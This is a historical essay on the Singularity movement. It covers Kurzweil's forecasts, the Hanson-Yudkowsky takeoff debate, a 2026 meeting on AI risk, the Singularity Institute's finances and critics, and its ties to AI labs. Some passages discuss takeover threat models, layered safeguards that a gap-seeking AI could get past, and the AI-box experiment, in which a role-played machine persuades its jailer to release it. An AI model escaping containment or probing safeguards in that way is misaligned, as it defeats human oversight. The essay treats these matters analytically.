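Kurzweil answered the objection that inventions are unpredictable by comparing inventors to the molecules of a gas. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas very accurately even though they can't predict the path of any one molecule. The comparison explains how technological progress could follow a smooth curve despite many failed projects, but it also implies that no single inventor has much effect on that curve.

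Kurzweil's advice follows from this. He had developed a flatbed scanner, a reading machine for the blind and speech-recognition software, and he said he began to plot trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. An inventor whose product takes five years to develop has to design it for the computers of five years' time. He advised everyone else mainly to stay alive. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman described three bridges to an unlimited life. Existing medicine would keep readers healthy until biotechnology could do better, and biotechnology would keep them alive until nanotechnology arrived. Kurzweil, who will turn 97 in 2045, reported taking about 250 supplements a day.

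Kurzweil's curves are a forecast, but they also give anyone who believes them a private motive to exercise, save money and design for future hardware. None of these would bring the Singularity any closer, which is why Kurzweil could define a Singularitarian as someone who has reflected on it rather than someone who works for it.

The activists objected to this. According to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in a school of "accelerating change", separate from Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. If the curve keeps rising through wars and depressions whatever any inventor does, it will presumably keep rising if one more programmer quits. Kurzweil could reply that the curve rises because of inventors' work, but inventors, unlike molecules, can read about the curve and decide to stop working.

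A more serious gap is that Kurzweil's curve measures how much computing people can buy but can't show what they will use it for or what goals the machines will have. Someone who fully accepts his dates of 2029 and 2045 could still spend a career trying to make the outcome a good one.

### Hanson's UberTool

A small institute can expect to change the world by building the first superhuman machine only if a small team can suddenly overtake everyone else. Hanson challenged this premise in November 2008 in a series of blog posts that MIRI later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book opens with a parable about venture capital.

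People can use tools to make better tools, as when a better lathe makes parts for an even better one. When this loop is short and strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially raised the world economy's growth rate for a long time.

Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions making them improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that the company had even that chance.

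He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart understood early what such tools would look like and led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, but if the plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for him. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

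Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from visiting the future to see modern software. Useful tools need a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world if UberTool couldn't.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming set too low a standard. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a tool would not talk that way.

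His main answer was "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this, along with the advantage built up from earlier successes, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's staff used better tools but still thought with the same brains, whereas an AI that improves its own program also improves its ability to make further improvements.

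Suppose, for illustration, that Engelbart's tools make a fifth of his team's work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. The team then works 1 / (0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22 times as fast. Even if that fifth took no time, the team would work only 1.25 times as fast as before. Tools that sped up all of the work would not have this limit.

Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs should build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools. The same arithmetic partly supports his doubt. If an AI does 95 percent of the work instantly, but still has to wait for experiments, new chips or other people's inventions for the remaining 5 percent, the whole project goes at most twenty times faster. That is an enormous speedup, but rivals who can buy a similar AI will soon match it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity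 hypothesis* that the case for AIs quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

Hanson thought economic growth could speed up sharply. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial age. Another step of similar size would have it doubling every three weeks to three months. But he doubted that one team would pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better name for part of the argument.

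Hanson listed conditions that help a winner pull far ahead, including designs that depend on a few crucial choices and prizes that are easy to seize and defend. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products hold a winner back. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the more even spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

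He concluded from the list that people who fear that one competitor will dominate should encourage whatever keeps competitors close together. The Singularity Institute had gone the other way in 2000, when Yudkowsky dropped his plan for open development by volunteers in favour of a private research team.

### Whether to fund a small institute

The dispute matters to a donor, though an institute's average influence can be the same either way. Suppose 10,000 people in the world are working on AI and an institute employs ten of them. If change is spread widely and everyone has equal influence, the institute has a thousandth of the total. If one team will take everything, and a team's chance of winning is proportional to its size, the institute has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having all the influence, which is the same on average.

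To consider the institute a good investment, a donor who expects a sudden takeover must also believe that a few deep insights matter more than the number of researchers, and that these ten people are unusually likely to have them. If each is ten times as likely as other researchers to find the crucial idea, the institute's chance rises to about one in a hundred. If Hanson is right that progress takes thousands of small insights, its chance is well below one in a thousand, because no outside community is improving what it keeps secret. Yudkowsky's case for funding therefore needed a claim like his 1998 remark that he personally thought he could do it.

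An institute that works on safety has a better argument if one machine may suddenly outrun the world, because people couldn't correct its faults afterwards and would need to have worked out precautions beforehand. Ten people could do that while everyone else is busy making AI more powerful. If change is gradual, people will find faults one at a time, and companies will often fix them because customers complain.

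Events up to 2026 resemble Hanson's picture more than the UberTool scenario. Large companies spent billions of dollars building the leading AI systems, starting from methods other researchers had published, and several stayed close together. This is weaker evidence about what happens once AIs do most of the research, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on one practical matter, as Hanson wrote in "We Agree: Get Froze", a post near the end of the book.

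### The meeting of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky argued about AI again on 9 January 2026, in an online meeting that Kurzweil opened. Vita-More (2025) had advertised it in *AI and Human Change* as a conversation between "four longtime friends with different views" and promised better questions, "not reassurances".

Yudkowsky told the others that if anyone builds a superintelligence by today's methods, everyone will die. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a firmly pro-AI writer, reports that Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project because engineers build systems whose inner workings they can't inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in any country that broke it. He would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

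More replied that people will also die if AI is not built, since everyone alive is dying of ageing. This applies his old demand that people count the benefits they lose when something is restricted. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the video, adds that he feared the worldwide authoritarian control needed to stop AI, and that he saw no reason why many AIs with different training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous to you as an AI with one such goal. More also said that good data for language models was running short and that the models had done nothing truly novel. The theorems that AI systems proved later that year are strong evidence against his claim about novelty.

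Sandberg took a position between them. He thought people could never prove a complex AI perfectly safe, but that several layers of imperfect safeguards might be good enough. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous failure in ten, independently of one another, only one failure in 10,000 gets past them all. But after 10,000 such failures, the chance that at least one has got through is 63 percent, and an AI that looked for the gaps would get through more often. According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, but said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. In a gradual transition, people could repair the gap after each accident, but Yudkowsky expects them to have no chance to do so after the first serious one.

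Sandberg took treaties seriously, but he warned that AI was becoming smaller and more efficient, which made it much harder to monitor than a uranium enrichment plant. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument against Bill Joy in 2001.

Vita-More preferred merging with AI to fearing it, and wanted people to give some weight to the machines' preferences. She pointed out that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned". On its page, the Human+ AI Project accuses Yudkowsky of presenting a possibility as inevitable and "treating speculation as prediction". Sandberg had made the same complaint in 1996 about people who were sure the Singularity would be wonderful.

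Yudkowsky had changed his views the most. On his website he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and at the meeting he was more pessimistic than before even about AI that people could inspect. He kept some hope for making humans more intelligent, partly because others can tell whether the enhancement has worked. He was also open to Sandberg's favourite route, copying human brains into computers, which he had ruled out in the Plan because it would take too long. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies might improve one copy at a time and watch for changes.

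More's doubts about a sudden leap changed little between the 1990s and 2026. At first they made him more cautious than a teenager who was in a hurry, but by 2026 they were his reason for wanting to go ahead.

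## What became of the projects

The Singularity Institute never built a seed AI. It gave up its programming language after two years and spent most of the next decade raising money, holding conferences and teaching people to reason. The forecasters and gradualists also achieved little of what they had planned for the organisations they founded. But some people who met in these circles later founded or financed the companies that now build leading AI systems.

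### A seed AI without programmers

The Institute launched the Flare project on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) attributes the cancellation to a greater focus on Friendly AI. This fits Yudkowsky's later account that in late 2002 he decided he wasn't ready to write an AI's code, which would have removed the need for a new language to write it in. The Institute nevertheless kept giving its purpose on its tax returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006.

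In a notice that the Foresight Institute published in April 2001, Yudkowsky described the Singularity Institute's current work as analysis and said it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. The Singularity Institute continued this advocacy after its programming work ended.

Much of the discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000 and that Yudkowsky named after Shock Level Four, the top of his scale of shock levels. There he tested Vinge's old claim that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of any prison. Yudkowsky played the machine in a typed conversation, and a volunteer played the jailer, who won by refusing to release it. Nathan Russell released the machine in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same that July. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. The choices of two volunteers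 from a friendly mailing list are weak evidence about how a trained guard would behave, but they are some evidence against the view that refusing is easy.

In April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talented people. So teaching rationality, which later looked like a separate cause, began partly as a way to recruit programmers.

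The Singularity Institute had hardly any money for salaries. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed its tax returns before deciding whether to donate. Yudkowsky was paid through research grants until 2005, and the Institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. A fundraising drive begun that summer had raised $35,000 over three months. The Institute had also launched a website about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics two days before the film *I, Robot* opened.

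### Thiel, the Summits and a Harry Potter story

Tyler Emerson became the Institute's executive director in March 2004, and it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. In December 2005, Peter Thiel, co-founder of the payments company PayPal, agreed to match donations up to $100,000. The fundraising drive raised the full $200,000. Part of the money was meant for new staff and part for a conference, the Singularity Summit.

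About 1,300 people came to the first Summit, at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Thiel moderated and Kurzweil gave the keynote. Max More, John Smart and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The audience heard the gradualist, the tracker of trends and the activist on the same day, which must have made it easy to miss how much they disagreed. Admission was free until 2008. The 2007 Summit cost the Institute $101,577, but by 2010 the event was making a small surplus.

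| Period | Money |
|---|---|
| End of 2004 | About $32,000 in hand |
| 2007 | $323,000 from three large donors, of which Thiel gave $125,000 |
| 2009 | Budget of $541,080 |
| The year to February 2011 | Income of $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000; expenses of about $500,000 |

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had wanted at least $100 million for seed AI research. Ten years after the Institute's founding, its funding was still far below that.

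The Singularity Institute supported one attempt to program a general AI. Ben Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and the following year he started OpenCog, an open-source project for which Google paid eleven summer interns. His work at the institute ended in 2010, and that October he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

Yudkowsky was by then writing for the public. He contributed essays to Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, founded the community site LessWrong in February 2009, and in 2010 began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry thinks like a scientist. At least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the Institute through the story, which made no mention of history ending in 2025. The form letter of 1996, by contrast, had been designed point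 by point to spread but never got past a draft.

The Institute's management was much weaker than its writing. In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, who had started as an intern two months earlier, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, or 22 percent of that year's budget. The Institute made her its chief compliance officer and later recovered some of the money.

### GiveWell's objections

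The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) first gave an opinion in June 2010, when its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he didn't consider the Institute a good place for a donor's money. In February 2011, GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff about its work and finances. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, and a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month.

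Karnofsky (2012) published his full criticism on LessWrong in May 2012. He asked readers to suppose that the Institute had written what it believed was an airtight argument that its machine would be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the Institute then switched the machine on. His reasons were that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that by the Institute's own reasoning a small error would be enough to cause disaster. Karnofsky gave no calculation, but if a proof depends on fifty independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 8 percent.

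Karnofsky thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool displays its recommendation and lets people decide whether to follow it, as Google Maps does with a route. An "agent" carries out its recommendation itself. He saw no reason why a very intelligent program couldn't be a tool, and he thought that people could use one to work out how to make an agent safe. In his view, the Institute was promoting the more dangerous approach by preparing to build a Friendly agent.

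In a comment collected under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky didn't wholly deny that a tool might be safer than an agent, but he argued that getting the mathematics right for a tool is not much easier. A systems administrator said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, gave them the power to act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky was right that tools would come first, but companies have since done what the administrator described. Language models first became popular as chatbots and now carry out long tasks on their own.

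Karnofsky also gave a probability of over 90 percent that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. That estimate now looks too high, because the leading AI companies employ many people to give their systems good goals. He was more accurate in guessing that the Institute's *theory* would probably be irrelevant. Engineers shape the behaviour of today's systems mostly through training and testing, not by proving theorems about their goals, and the Institute's own team working on that kind of theory left in June 2024.

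The rest of Karnofsky's criticism was that the Institute published little for its size, had not tested its claim to unusual rationality by achieving anything outsiders would find impressive, and had let a contractor steal a fifth of its budget. He was also unsure whether its best-known supporters agreed with it. From their talks at the Summits, he gathered that Thiel wanted faster innovation and that Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. If he had read Thiel correctly, Thiel, who provided between a third and a half of the Institute's income, was paying for enthusiasm about technology, while Yudkowsky was warning that the most important technology would kill everyone by default. Karnofsky concluded that people who cared about the Institute's mission would probably do more for it by withholding their money.

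Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, largely agreed about the past. He said that he had no management experience and had solved nearly every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never been able to run the organisation and had known it, and he had said much the same in the Plan twelve years earlier.

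Muehlhauser's longer answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, followed in July. One sceptic summed up most of it as "yes we are bad but we will improve". In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that the board had expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft, but had reported it anyway because it thought it owed them honesty. He had also read that embezzlers often move from one charity to the next because nobody prosecutes them. Muehlhauser admitted that the accounts were not yet orderly enough for an outside audit.

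Karnofsky went on to lead the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had given the Institute more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is about 27 times the Institute's 2009 budget. The grants don't show that anyone had refuted his 2012 objections, since a funder can doubt a theory and still want somebody to work on it.

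### The Institute sells its name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit. It also took over the Singularity Institute's name, and on 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Michael Anissimov, who had handled the Institute's publicity, left that month. The Institute turned to small workshops on logic and probability, having held the first in November 2012.

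Its stated purpose had been changing for longer than its name. In 2007, "create" gave way to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI. By 2010 the aim was to develop theory, foster a research community and improve humanity's chances of survival. The version of 2013 begins with ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and building one comes last, to be done "as necessary". An organisation founded to cause the Singularity had become one that expected other people to cause it. (It now wants nobody to.)

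### What the forecasters and gradualists left

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and its directors called its mission essentially completed. That mission was largely to spread ideas, so critics could not hold them to a deadline as they could with Yudkowsky's Plan. The ideas had spread, but no one had yet stopped ageing or revived a frozen patient.

The newsletter Roots of Progress said, in a post written while research on the subject was still under way, that the Extropians seemed to have disbanded "without directly accomplishing much". Max More objected in a comment that two graduate students had started the Extropy Institute with no money, before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". He also credited people from the community with creating Bitcoin and developing AI and neural networks.

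These claims vary in strength. Hal Finney received the first Bitcoin payment, and Nick Szabo had proposed a similar currency, so Extropians were plainly close to its origins, but nobody has established who invented it. The claim about neural networks is much weaker, because the best-known researchers who developed them worked in university departments with no connection to the Extropians. More's claim about the novelist Charles Stross is better supported, since Stross by his own account took many of the ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. In 1996 subscribers complained that people who expected a Singularity neglected cryonics. More, who had probably warned them about passivity, later ran the leading cryonics organisation for a decade.

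John Smart, who wanted people to watch the Singularity approach, was slow to produce a planned book. In September 2000, his Singularity Watch site still listed it as due that summer. He later founded a small non-profit to study accelerating change, which held conferences at Stanford from 2003 to 2005. The first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford in 2006, drew on the same interests but had a much richer backer.

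Kurzweil's side had the most money behind it. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started Singularity University in 2008. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) lists Google, Cisco, Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech among its corporate founders. The school helped start-ups and established firms such as Coca-Cola adopt fast-improving technologies. Pueyo, an ecologist who favours a smaller economy, thinks it can be interpreted as an attempt to make the Singularity arrive sooner. That seems to overstate what the school could do, since Kurzweil holds that technological progress accelerates whatever any single organisation does. Teaching managers about that progress is also a good business whether or not he is right.

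### Introductions and investments

The strongest link between this movement and the AI laboratories is the Summit of August 2010, where Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke. They founded the AI company DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman. The Institute's Canadian branch had earlier given Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. Hassabis has said that they used the Summit to meet Thiel, and that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

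| Person | Connection with the Institute | Connection with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Prize winner; Summit speaker | Co-founded DeepMind |
| Peter Thiel | Largest early donor | Invested in DeepMind; pledged money to OpenAI |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Matched donations in 2010–11 | Invested in DeepMind; led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | Joined a phone call about the Institute in 2011 | Worked at OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic |

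Some of these connections are weak evidence of influence, including the one in the last row. Amodei joined a call in which Tallinn and Karnofsky discussed whether the Institute deserved support, so he had heard its arguments ten years before he co-founded a company that takes them seriously. But he could have heard them in many other places, and the record of the call doesn't show that it changed his plans.

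Claims of influence need still more care. In the correspondence that followed, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is good evidence that Yudkowsky had persuaded someone who built AI, but it isn't evidence that Looks built anything differently as a result.

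Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the boldest claim when he wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account of that decision carries some weight. But he was also teasing a man who had spent years telling people like him to stop, and he suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for accelerating AI.

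### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Altman's remark summarizes an argument that troubles many people who worry about AI. Anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world has to convince listeners that somebody could build it. Some of those listeners will decide to build it themselves, because they want the power or don't trust whoever else might get there first. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI in 2015 partly out of fear of what Google might do with DeepMind, and several of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company. Each group could say it was responding to the danger, and the result was three well-funded competitors.

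Damien Sullivan had foreseen something like this in 1996, when he worried that Yudkowsky's form letter would recruit Nazis and survivalists. The recruits were instead ambitious people who believed they would be more responsible than their rivals.

The technical advances owed little to the movement. In 2012 a group at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips, and this persuaded far more engineers than any Singularity Summit did. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the design behind today's language models. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with a successful career in video games, might well have found another investor. Without the Summit, someone would very likely still be building powerful AI in 2026, though the work could easily have started a year or two later and with fewer companies.

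The warnings also led some people to work on AI safety. The warnings did more harm than good only if the time lost mattered more than the attention gained. Without them, the same machines might have arrived a little later, in a world where hardly anyone had thought about the machines' goals. There is no way to test this, and most of the people best placed to judge have a stake in the answer.

### The claim that prediction made AI seem inevitable

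Fisher and Severini, by contrast, think the movement left a "blueprint" for experts who forecast AI, including many who would never call themselves Singularitarians. Its outline comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, in which technology accelerates, an intelligence explosion follows, and everyone races to be first because the advantage is so large. They find the same pattern in Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" and in Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, though Suleyman tries to distance himself from the movement.

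Bostrom is Fisher and Severini's most interesting example. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates endorsed, he rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68 percent of the respondents in one set of surveys came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and only 31 percent of the people invited replied. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed Singularitarian ideas, and that the survey results were therefore the old prediction expressed as percentages. This is plausible, but they infer it from who was likely to answer, and nobody asked the respondents where they had got their dates.

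Their main conclusion is that if powerful people believe general AI is certain to come, each has a reason to get there before the others, so the belief helps to make itself true. Lyle Burkhead had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1999, when he said that he saw no reason to spend time and money on something that would happen anyway. Burkhead cared about whether it would happen, but a company also cares about who will own it, so a belief in inevitability encourages investors even though it discourages volunteers.

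Thiel and Tallinn invested in DeepMind when it had nothing to sell, and OpenAI's founders raised pledges of a billion dollars for a non-profit. Belief in a coming superhuman machine must have been a large part of the reason. But once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, a company could want a share of the market without having any view about the Singularity.

Other critics put less weight on prediction and more on what the idea leaves out. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that visions of superintelligence and life in space flatter the billionaires who pay for them and excuse them from attending to present problems. Pueyo had objected earlier to the way people who followed Yudkowsky asked only whether a superintelligence would be friendly or hostile, as though this depended on its programmers alone. He wrote down what the firms in an economy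 keep for themselves:

retained earnings = output − wages − depreciation and payments to owners − taxes.

Firms that keep more of their income can grow faster. So if every firm's AI works as intended and no government interferes, competition favours the firms that pay the least to workers, to the state and eventually even to their own shareholders. People could end up with nothing even though every machine had obeyed. Pueyo assumes a nearly unrestrained market and firms that can do without human owners, and neither exists today. But the Institute's engineers could not have removed the danger he describes by getting the machine's goals right. The members of Yudkowsky's first mailing list had agreed to leave ethics and philosophy to others, so they would have had little reason to discuss it.
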